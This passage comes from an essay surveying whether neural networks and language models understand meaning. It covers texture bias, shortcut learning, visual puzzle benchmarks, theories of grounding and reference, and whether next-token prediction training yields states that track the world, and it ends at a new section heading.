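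| Viewer | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The older ResNet-50's score fell most when the shapes of parts were no longer intact. If the network had relied mainly on texture, its score should have fallen most when texture was reduced. Better training more than doubled the same network's score on images without intact part shapes, and CLIP's scores were close to people's on every measure.

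Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions brought CLIP closer to human vision. Similarly, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision networks still favoured texture on a test where texture and shape conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. But captions may not be essential. In Burgert and colleagues' results, DeiT, a network trained without captions, kept 73 percent of its accuracy when the shapes of parts were disrupted.

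The two sides disagree partly about what counts as texture, since a small piece of outline repeated across a picture could count as texture or shape. Both sides' results show that the CNNs of 2018 relied much more than people do on small details, and both sides agree that different training can change this a good deal.

### Grass instead of cows

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat texture bias as one case of a wider problem. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails when conditions change. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow". Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible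 on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated the category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them which one the researchers intended.

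Bender and her co-authors made the same kind of point when they cited tests in which BERT had relied on accidental clues. Geirhos and colleagues mention one of these tests, in which BERT could often pick out the right line of argument just by using the presence of the word "not". They recommend never crediting a network with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut could explain its success.

They also describe shortcuts in animals and people. Some rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. A student who memorises a chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam may beat a classmate who understands the subject.

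### What do the mistakes show?

The rats could follow a smell through a maze, although this wasn't the ability the researchers credited them with. A classifier that relies on grass may similarly represent grass quite well. Its mistake with the cow on the beach shows that its "cow" state does stand for something, but for the wrong thing or a mixture of things. Geirhos and colleagues call such mistakes failures to generalise "in the intended direction". Their networks did generalise, for instance by confidently labelling an abstract pattern "guitar".

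The view that these networks have a different kind of understanding is harder to defend. A person who understands what a cow is can recognise one on a beach, because she knows that a cow is still a cow wherever it stands. If a network can't recognise cows without grass, it is reasonable to say that it doesn't understand what cows are, whatever else it has learned. If its sensitivity to grass counted as a different kind of understanding, the word "understanding" would apply to nearly anything that tracks something.

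But the mistake shows that one network lacks understanding, which doesn't prove that pattern learning can never produce it. Geirhos and his colleagues changed which features ResNet-50 relied on by changing the training pictures while keeping the learning method the same. A sceptic who blames pattern learning has to explain why more of it, on better data, reduces the mistakes. Fewer mistakes don't prove understanding either, since the network may have found a shortcut that nobody has tested for.

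Lenci adds that people often rely on shallow cues to understand sentences when a rough interpretation is good enough. He argues that if this makes a system a stochastic parrot, people often behave like stochastic parrots too. But he thinks people differ in that they don't have to rely on these cues. Asking whether a system can manage without shortcuts is more useful than asking whether it ever takes them, because researchers can then look at cases in which the easy cue gives the wrong answer.

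Newer models make different mistakes. In *BabyVision* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues gave vision-language models 388 picture puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Adults got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent and did worse than six-year-olds in a small pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent, and no model got more than 20.5 percent on counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack. *KidVis* (2026), a similar test with ten kinds of task, also found a large gap between models and people, and that larger models weren't consistently better.

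These scores come from models from around the end of 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since. The models may also have struggled partly because they had to answer in words. Chen and colleagues observe that people solve many of these puzzles by tracing or drawing. When the researchers let image generators draw the answer, the results on tracking tasks were promising but unreliable.

Low scores on *BabyVision* are good evidence that a model sees badly, but poor evidence about whether it understands language. An adult blind from birth couldn't solve any of these picture puzzles but can still understand language. The scores count against a model's understanding only if its makers claim that it understands words *because* it can see.

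### Does the argument collapse once models take images?

Many critics claim, or come close to claiming, that language models lack understanding because they lack sensory grounding. Goldstein and Levinstein call this argument fragile because it depends on a feature that not all models share. Even if a text-only model can't represent the world, they say, that would gain the sceptic little. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, also works for images, and developers can train a single network on both text and images.

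Lenci reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with older artificial intelligence programs, which used symbols such as DOG that nobody knew how to connect with messy data from a camera. Neural networks represent both words and images as lists of numbers, so engineers can train them to connect the two. Lenci concludes that Bender and Koller's argument isn't a "killing argument" against this kind of model, because its ungrounded representations of words need not stay ungrounded.

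Bender and Koller can accept most of this, because they restricted their argument to systems that learn only from form. Captions also supply the link between pictures and words that was missing from their thought experiment about jumping dogs. The fragility charge therefore shows that their argument applies less to today's chatbots than many people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" suppose, but it doesn't refute the argument.

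In her post of May 2026, Bender concedes that one can argue that models of images and text meet the 2020 paper's definition of understanding, though only "in an extremely thin way". She probably calls it thin because a photograph might connect "mango" with the look of a mango, but no photograph shows what "mortgage", "although" or "last Tuesday" means. That definition also requires the listener to recover what a speaker wants to get across, which a caption and its photograph do little to teach. The 2021 paper's claim that nobody is trying to say anything through a model's text still applies to these models, because it doesn't depend on the kind of data used to train them.

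Even a limited connection between words and the world may support a lot of understanding. Bender's concession about a "toe hold" outside language applies to vision-language models, which have had millions of demonstrations of what words refer to. A sceptic who accepts that concession can't dismiss these models just because many words refer to nothing that a picture could show. It matters more whether a model uses pictures to interpret words, and sometimes it may not. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models scored 42.9 percent on a test of college-level questions about images without seeing the images.

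### Do text and image networks end up alike?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images organise things more similarly as they improve. If text contained too little information about the world, they would be expected to organise things very differently. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as saying that images and text are both projections of a single underlying reality, like two shadows of one object, and that networks that get good at modelling either converge on the structure that produced both.

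Researchers can test this without knowing what any number inside a network means. They give one network photographs and the other descriptions of the same things, then check whether both networks treat the same things as similar. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that Huh and colleagues found closer agreement between more capable language models and larger vision models, although nobody had trained the models together. The paper's own comparisons of many models also found agreement, including on fine distinctions that matched human judgements.

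Such agreement could exist without affecting what the networks do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) addresses this by examining how internal states affect output. For each word, or each category in an image classifier, the researchers found the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that output. The directions in different networks mostly matched after a rotation, as two maps of the same towns match once both have north at the top. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of a picture inside a vision-language model. This changed the model's report of what object was in that region, but not its reports of other regions.

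This match is evidence against the view that a text-only model's internal states have nothing to do with what things look like. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vision-language model also learned from text, which may explain some of the match. Convergence in general could also have another cause. People take the photographs and write the text, and they choose subjects for both according to the same interests. Two networks could therefore agree because their training data reflects those interests, rather than because both learned the structure of the world.

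Bender and Koller can also reply to the evidence of convergence. A map with no place names can have every town in the right position, and you still may not be able to tell which country it shows. To find the rotation, the researchers had to match some of the words in one network with the same words in the other, and nobody does this for a text-only model. But if matching some of the words is enough to line up most of the rest, a text-only model is missing much less than a learner starting from nothing.

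## Does contact with the world separate the cases?

Many sceptics believe that a system understands a word only if something connects its use of the word to what the word is about. Researchers call this connection grounding. A map with no place names lacks only this kind of connection, between its marks and the places they stand for. The sceptics believe that a text-only model lacks it too, and therefore doesn't understand words.

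The criterion avoids the overgeneralisation objection if a child has the required connection to the world and a text-only model doesn't. That depends on what kind of connection counts, and people who argue about grounding often have different kinds in mind.

### Four ways to be connected to a platypus

Suppose Nora has never seen a platypus, or even a picture of one. She has read that it is a furry, egg-laying Australian mammal with a bill like a duck's, and that the male has venomous spurs on its back legs. Compare her with a text-only model whose training data included a lot of writing about platypuses, and with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has a "platypus" category.

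A zookeeper who looks after platypuses has at least four connections to them. She senses them, and she acts on them when she feeds them or moves them to another tank. Her word "platypus" has a causal history that leads back to the animals through the people she learned it from and the people they learned it from. Some of her internal states carry information about platypuses, in the sense that one could learn about the animals from those states, as one can learn about a fire from its smoke.

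Nora has only the causal history and the information. The classifier has received signals from platypuses through photographs, but has never acted on one. If understanding required sensing, the classifier would meet the requirement for "platypus" and Nora would not. That can't be right, since Nora could explain what a platypus is and the classifier could not. The requirement would also rule out words like "quark" and "Napoleon", which everybody agrees people understand even though nobody alive has seen either one.

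A defender of sensing could reasonably reply that Nora has watched ducks, stroked fur and eaten eggs, so she can form an idea of a platypus from things she has met. On this version of the criterion, only some words need a direct connection to the world, and descriptions can extend it to the rest. A text-only model has no directly connected words to start from. This version is much more plausible, and it fits Bender's remark that a learner with a toehold could get a long way. But its defender still has to explain why the starting words must be connected through the senses, and most of the theories that philosophers have proposed don't require that.

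### Information, barometers and cows

One tradition that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss in their survey of theories of representation explains representation in terms of information. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that a platypus is in view exactly when, under suitable background conditions, the probability that one is in view, given that state, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make this more probable.

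The difference matters for the classifier. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 shows a platypus, and that the classifier's "platypus" state occurs for 90 percent of those pictures and for 0.1 percent of the others (the numbers are invented). Then

P(platypus | state) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.47

The state raises the probability of a platypus from 0.001 to 0.47, so it easily meets the weaker definition. It meets Dretske's definition only if the background conditions exclude the pictures that cause the false alarms.

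Nora and the text-only model can't detect a nearby platypus unless somebody mentions it, but both carry information about platypuses in general. After "Unlike most mammals, the platypus", the model might give "lays" a high probability. If platypuses bore live young, zoologists would have written different sentences, and training on those sentences would have given "lays" a lower probability. The information reached both Nora and the model through zoologists. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, if representing the world means carrying information about it, nothing in particular prevents language models from doing so.

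This is a low standard. One reader of a similar account of language models objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The objection need not refute the criterion, which gives only a necessary condition for understanding. But meeting a condition this easy is only weak evidence that a text-only model understands.

A state can also carry information about several things at once, and philosophers use causal theories to explain which of them it represents. A low barometer reading makes both low air pressure and rain more probable, yet we take the reading to be about pressure. In 1977, the philosopher Dennis Stampe published a theory that bases representation on the causal correlations that hold in normal conditions. Air pressure causes the reading when a barometer works normally, so if the needle sticks, the reading is a mistake about pressure. By similar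 reasoning, a sceptic could say that a text-only model's "platypus" state is about text, because text normally causes it.

Jerry Fodor's theory seems to favour the sceptic too. A horse on a dark night might make somebody think "cow". Fodor held that the thought is still about cows, because horses would not cause it unless cows did, while cows would cause it even if horses didn't. Platypuses could not cause a state in a text-only model unless text did, which suggests that the state is about text rather than platypuses.

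This reasoning also applies to Nora, because platypuses could have affected her only through text. They affect even the zookeeper's eyes only through light, and we don't conclude that her thoughts are about light. Every causal chain from an animal to a thought has links in the middle. The sceptic needs to explain why the chain may run through light, or through Nora's books, but not through a training set. Many philosophers decide which link a state is about by asking what the state is *for*, which depends on how evolution, learning or training produced it.

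### Can a model borrow a word's reference?

The information theories require a connection between the world and a system's internal states. Externalists about reference, such as Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, look instead at the word's history. They argue that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, which the speaker may not know.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to text-only models. They adapt Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to resemble something meaningful. In their version, ants at a picnic form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

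Luke's only belief about Peano comes from a single mistaken sentence and is true only of Gödel, yet his message still refers to Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have been talking about Gödel, and what he said would have been true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. He took the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

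Putnam's best-known argument for externalism concerns Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that its rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because that was the liquid each group had used it for. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she calls an elm a beech.

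"Platypus" has a history of this sort. The English naturalist George Shaw published the first scientific description of the animal in 1799, working from a dried skin sent from Australia. Nora's use of the word goes back through books and other people to animals like that one, and so do the occurrences of "platypus" in a language model's training data. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a text-only model receives forms with particular histories, rather than form alone, and that a history can fix what a word refers to even if the user has no access to it.

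Suppose another planet, Twin Earth, has an unrelated species that looks and behaves exactly like a platypus, and its people have written exactly the same books as we have. A model trained there could have exactly the same parameters as one trained here. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a word's history matters to what it refers to, "platypus" could still refer to our species when our model produces it and to theirs when their model does.

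Mandelkern and Linzen's argument leaves much of Bender and Koller's untouched because it addresses a different question. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how forms relate to meanings, while their own paper asks whether the model's words refer to anything. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke hardly understands who Peano was, and a model might be in the same position with every word it uses.

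### Who belongs to the community?

Luke can use "Peano" to refer to Peano because, unlike ants, he belongs to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether language models are more like Luke or the ants. They don't claim to settle it, but they say models at least look more like Luke, since models use words in ordinary ways.

Language models are best at learning connections between words. It would therefore be odd for a sceptic to rely on requiring members of the community to draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree".

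A more serious difficulty is that "platypus" may refer to platypuses only if the speaker intends it to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel. It might instead be to use the word for whatever others use it for. Children presumably have such an intention without being able to describe it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism doesn't show that reference requires no intentions. Externalism shows that reference doesn't require much knowledge, but a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature.

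Externalists disagree about whether language models can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin thinks externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for plain language models, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the standard theories are too centred on humans to apply to language models.

Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to feel that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber.

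Most people would probably react that way, but their reaction is weak evidence about language models, because Izzy has a human brain and we naturally imagine that he is lonely and wants to leave. His case suggests that a screen full of text could be enough contact with the world for somebody who already has a mind. The dispute is about whether the same screen would be enough for a system that may not have one.

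### The printed book

Borrowed reference seems too easy to acquire. The word "platypus" in a printed encyclopaedia also refers to platypuses, because somebody in the right community wrote it. If the criterion required only that connection, the encyclopaedia would meet it, and so would a photocopy, so the criterion would not separate things that might understand from things that plainly don't.

Unlike a book, a language model produces sentences nobody has written before, but those sentences can still borrow the reference of old words. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald call a harder case the novel reference problem. Suppose you tell a chatbot that a zoo has a newborn platypus and ask it to choose a name. If it picks "Dorothea" and uses the name consistently, it seems to be referring to that platypus by a name no earlier speaker had used for it, which a book can't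 do. One could still say that "Dorothea" refers only because you accepted the name, and it isn't clear how to decide between the two descriptions.

Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that the words in a book refer, because their argument is about words, not understanding. The objection is stronger against anyone who infers that a model understands its words from the fact that they refer.

### Meaning as a web of concepts

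The theories so far all make meaning depend on a link to the platypus itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning needs such a link. In their view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. They object that the octopus argument assumes reference determines meaning, and reply that a word can have meaning without referring to anything. For example, people know what "unicorn" means even though it refers to nothing.

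On this account, Nora understands "platypus" because she connects it with mammals, eggs, bills, venom and Australia, and would draw the right conclusions if told that an animal was a platypus. A text-only model might have very similar connections. The image classifier has almost none. It may treat pictures of platypuses as closer to pictures of beavers than to pictures of buses, but it has no concept of an egg to connect with either animal. Conceptual role therefore favours the text-only model over the classifier, which is the opposite of the result for sensing.

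The theory works best for words such as "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as concepts that people don't directly ground in perception. Piantadosi and Hill add that to tell what a model means, one has to look at how its internal states relate to one another, because its design, training data and training objective don't show it. If they are right, the premise about form can't by itself settle whether a model understands, since it concerns only the training data.

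The main objection is that a web of concepts can be consistent even if it describes nothing real. An encyclopaedia of imaginary animals could describe a creature in as much detail as zoologists have described the platypus, with no contradictions, and the relations between its entries wouldn't show that the creature doesn't exist. Twin Earth raises a related problem, since people on both planets connect "water" with the same ideas but refer to different liquids. Conceptual role may explain a good deal about Nora's understanding of the word "platypus", but it doesn't explain why the word is about platypuses.

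One could combine the theories, so that history fixes what "platypus" refers to and the web provides the understanding. A text-only model might then have both reference and understanding. A sceptic would have to argue that the model's web is too thin or unreliable, or that history and the web together still leave something out. Researchers are divided, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

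### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. If a network converts the word "platypus" into a vector and relates it only to other vectors, it isn't obvious why any of them should be about an animal. They try to work out what would count as a solution.

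Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation of "platypus" with platypuses. Sensorimotor grounding connects it with the system's own sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a bill. Relational grounding connects it with representations of other words, such as "mammal". In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they mean the same animal. Epistemic grounding connects the word with stored facts, for instance in a database.

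Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding link representations to more representations. A mental image of a platypus, or a database entry for one, must itself be about platypuses before it can help the word "platypus" to be about them. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences those words permit.

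Surprisingly, they place sensory experience on the same side of this division as text, and they defend the choice with a thought experiment. Imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person ever sees, hears, feels and does. Engineers give one to millions of babies and later train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording from an earlier part. Its representation of "platypus" would have rich links to how the animal looks and moves. But the network would never have had contact with a platypus or anything else. Like a text-only model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world.

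The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the network would also talk better than a language model. They regard this as a difference of degree. A sceptic who thinks text is too far removed from the world has to say whether these recordings are too far removed as well, and if they are, so are photographs.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, referential grounding has two conditions, which they state most clearly in the journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). The system's states must carry information about the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. They think text-only models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. In a later post about the paper, they compare this with how people learn about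 quarks from testimony, diagrams and books, but add that people, unlike language models, don't depend on such sources for everything. To argue that models meet the second condition, they rely mainly on further training that rewards factually accurate answers.

### Why images and robots aren't enough

If those are the conditions, a text-only model can meet both, so images are not necessary. They are not sufficient either, because a network that takes in pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a poor candidate for referential grounding, although it learned from pictures, because nothing in its training gave its states the function of representing the world accurately.

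Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that connecting a language model to a robot doesn't always make the model's internal states more grounded. In SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moves the robot. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot finds the apple, so its states are as grounded as they were before it was connected. For newer systems such as RT-2, engineers train a single network on images, language and the robot's actions. That training favours internal states that help the robot succeed, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think it may well add to the grounding.

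The argument about robots is convincing, because a body that teaches a model nothing can hardly help it understand. The verdict on CLIP is harder to accept. Captions mostly describe what is in the picture, so CLIP matches them better if its states track what is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept similar reasoning when they suggest that predicting text may sometimes favour states that track the world, at least in narrow domains such as board games. They would need to explain why that reasoning doesn't extend to matching a photograph of a platypus with the caption "platypus in a stream". An ordinary image classifier seems to do better than CLIP by their standard, since a label counts as correct only if the photograph shows what the label names.

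Other philosophers question the result more broadly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say plainly that it isn't, and see it as something a system may need before it can understand. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks the cells understand edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's states could represent features of the world that match no human concept, so a state that responds to "platypus" might be grounded in something other than platypuses.

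### Where the criterion draws the line

The table shows which connections each of the five test cases has to the things its words or labels are about. It describes typical cases, and a "yes" in the last two columns can include very indirect connections.

| Case | Senses them | Acts on them | Words with the right history | Carries information about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | No | No | Yes, if it can borrow them | Yes, through what people wrote |
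| Image classifier | Through photographs | No | Only through the engineers' list of labels | Yes, about what a photograph shows |
| Vision-language model | Through photographs | Only if engineers train it to control something | Yes, if it can borrow them | Yes, from text and photographs |
| Sighted child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult blind from birth | Yes, except by sight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

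Action is the only column that separates both people from all three machines. But it would be a poor test for sceptics to adopt, because a person who had never been able to move would fail it and a robot trained like RT-2 would pass. The text-only model passes the tests of history and information. It fails the test of sensing, but the classifier passes, which is acceptable if sensing is only one requirement among several. The classifier can still fail because it has no information about platypuses except how they look.

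The strongest version of the sceptics' argument requires sensing to connect some words to the world, after which descriptions can supply the rest. A child meets this requirement, and so does a blind adult, who has touched, heard and smelled much of what she talks about. A text-only model doesn't, but a vision-language model does, even if its contact with the world is thin. The requirement therefore separates text-only models from the other cases, roughly as Bender and Koller did, but it doesn't separate people from the many current chatbots that learned from images.

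Even against a text-only model, the criterion works only if sentences can never produce understanding without experience of seeing and touching things, and none of these theories establishes that. Nora learned about platypuses entirely from other people's sentences, and she understands the word because she could connect those sentences with things she had seen and touched. Information and causal history reach a text-only model through the same books that Nora read, so the sceptic's case rests on the experience she brought to them.

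## Does the training objective separate the cases?

Sceptics can argue that Nora and a text-only model may also differ in what their internal states are for, not just in experience. Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text, so the function of its "platypus" state would be to make some words more probable and others less. Keeping track of an animal isn't part of that function, even if the state happens to carry information about one. Nora's brain, however, evolved in creatures that had to keep track of animals to survive.

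This criterion concerns what training rewards, not how a system learns, so it doesn't automatically apply to every system that learns from patterns. It is also based on a well-developed theory of representation.

### What a toad's internal state is for

Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by its function, and explains the function by the state's history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) compares representations with organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection kept hearts for their pumping. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this idea to mental states in 1984, and Karen Neander later developed a version for perception.

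In Neander's example, a toad's visual state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things because that response helped earlier toads catch flies. If the state occurs when nothing is there, it has failed at its function and misrepresents the scene. The theory can therefore explain error, which is difficult for theories based only on information, since smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

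The toad also shows a weakness of the theory. If a toad snaps at a dark pellet that somebody flicks past it, Neander would say that the toad's state was accurate, since the pellet was small, dark and moving. Millikan would say that the state was mistaken, because she looks at what the rest of the toad needs it for, which is getting food. The same history of selection fits both answers. A language model's "platypus" state has this problem too, because training may have preserved it both for making the right words probable and for tracking facts about platypuses.

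Defenders of the theory usually accept that learning can create functions too, since evolution can't have given anybody a state for tracking iPads, and Nora's ancestors probably never met a platypus. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can also create functions, because it keeps parameters that lower the penalty, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to parameters aren't, because both processes give us a standard for whether the system is working properly.

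Some philosophers reject teleosemantics because of Swampman, an imaginary creature from a 1987 paper by Donald Davidson. Swampman is an exact physical copy of a person, produced by a freak event. It has no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that its states have no functions and that it isn't thinking about anything. Anyone who believes that Swampman would understand English can't also hold that a language model fails to understand just because of how developers trained it.

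### Predicting a physics textbook

Goldstein and Levinstein read the parrots argument as a claim about what training selects for. They reply that a state can have the function of representing the world because it has the function of predicting words. For example, they say that some grasp of physics would help to predict the words in a physics textbook.

Suppose the textbook contains this exercise: "A ball falls from a height of 20 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it reaches the ground after 2 seconds." The time comes from the formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 10 metres per second squared. A network that has learned only that small numbers are common in such sentences might give "2" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.6. A network that relates the time to the height might give it 0.95, for a penalty of 0.05 (the probabilities are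 invented).

If the next exercise starts from 45 metres, the answer is 3 seconds. The first network's guess stays the same and the second network's changes. Memorising answers would help only with heights that had already come up. Over many exercises, training should therefore favour parameters that relate height to time as gravity does.

If a toad's state can have the function of detecting flies because detecting them led to offspring, the network's state can have the function of tracking falling balls because tracking them led to the right token. A sceptic could object that training rewarded the network for the token "2" and not for any fact about a ball, but the same objection would apply to the toad, since natural selection rewarded toads for having offspring, not for detecting flies.

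However, the reward depends on what somebody wrote. An old book based on Aristotle's physics might say that a ball twice as heavy falls twice as fast, and training would reward the network for predicting that false sentence too. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes pretraining as stabilising a disposition to produce statistically probable continuations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) concludes that language models imitate people's compressed model of the world rather than the world itself.

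A network that predicts both books well has to keep track of who is writing as well as how things fall. This makes its connection to falling balls less direct but doesn't remove it, because most of what physicists write about falling balls depends on how balls fall. Nora also learned zoologists' picture of the platypus, including any mistakes in it.

### The parallel with evolution

Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, yet it has produced animals that see, remember and solve problems. People often cite this example in response to the common doubt that a system trained only to predict text could do anything else.

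Scott Alexander uses this parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that everything about the human brain goes back to what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people doing a maths problem are thinking about maths, not about sex or how a good grade might eventually help them have children. A monk can choose celibacy with a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. In the same way, he says, next-token prediction shaped a language model, but the process inside it need not look like calculating which tokens usually go together.

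His example is a study by Anthropic, an AI company, of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to compare the number of characters on the line with the usual length of a line. It represents these quantities as positions on a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curve. Nobody designed this method or could have deduced it from the training objective. The study shows that training a model to predict text can produce complex mechanisms, but because line breaks are a feature of text, it doesn't show that these mechanisms represent anything outside text.

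Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution. They describe next-token prediction as a method for acquiring a language, and the method implies nothing about how the learner will use the language. In training, the model gradually learns which strings belong to the language. Bender and Koller could accept this, because which strings belong to a language is a fact about form. For meaning, Gomes and Shyam rely on a separate argument that text contains knowledge about the world. They add that rejecting the slogan "just a next-token predictor" doesn't establish that models have any cognitive abilities.

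In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object that calling LLMs just next-token predictors explains too little. Their example is two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that can't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and bad on whisking eggs. Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish this description from the claim that LLMs are parrots, because a next-token predictor might be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting tokens.

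The parallel with evolution refutes the general claim that a system can only do what its objective specifies, but it doesn't show that any particular system does more. Some cavefish have lost the eyes their ancestors had, because sight is no help in the dark. Selection favoured reproduction in both environments but produced eyes in only one. So to know whether training on prediction produces states that track the world, we need to know when tracking the world improves prediction.

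### When is a shortcut good enough?

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, worked out part of the answer mathematically. He assumes that the world can be in various states, W, and that a network encodes them as X, perhaps merging some of them. If C is the preceding text and Y the next token, the lowest average penalty the network can reach is

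H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the state of the world, since writers can phrase the same thing differently. The second is the extra penalty for merging states. It is zero exactly when the network merges only states whose differences never affect the next token in training.

In the physics textbook, suppose that half the exercises take place on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 and a ball takes 5 seconds to fall 20 metres. A network that ignores the difference between the Earth and the Moon can do no better than give "2" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each. Its average penalty on such exercises is ln 2, or about 0.69, while a network that distinguishes the two places can get close to zero. If only one exercise in 100 is set on the Moon, the average penalty for ignoring the difference is only 0.06. If two states of the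 world would lead people to write exactly the same things, training does not reward the network for distinguishing them.

Dalla Riva therefore expects pressure towards simplicity to remove distinctions that contribute little to prediction. Their absence might not show until somebody uses the model for something else, such as a long series of questions about the Moon. His theorem applies to the best possible predictor with a given encoding, and he says it doesn't prove that real training will find that predictor. He used very small models in his experiments so that he could observe everything in the theory.

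A similar debate about evolution concerns whether selection favours accurate perception. Dalla Riva cites the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues, who found in 2015 that selection for a single task generally favours perceptions that don't match the world. In later simulations, Berke and colleagues found that selection for many tasks reversed this. Predicting the whole internet looks more like many tasks than one, so it should favour tracking the world. But the theorem only establishes which states of the world a network has to distinguish. A network could distinguish heights of 20 and 45 metres by using the formula or by storing a table of popular exercises, and textbooks do tend to reuse heights that give whole numbers of seconds.

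The objective therefore doesn't show whether a model tracks the world. Tracking the world could help it predict, but training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and sometimes a shortcut lowers it almost as much.

### Training on ratings and correct answers

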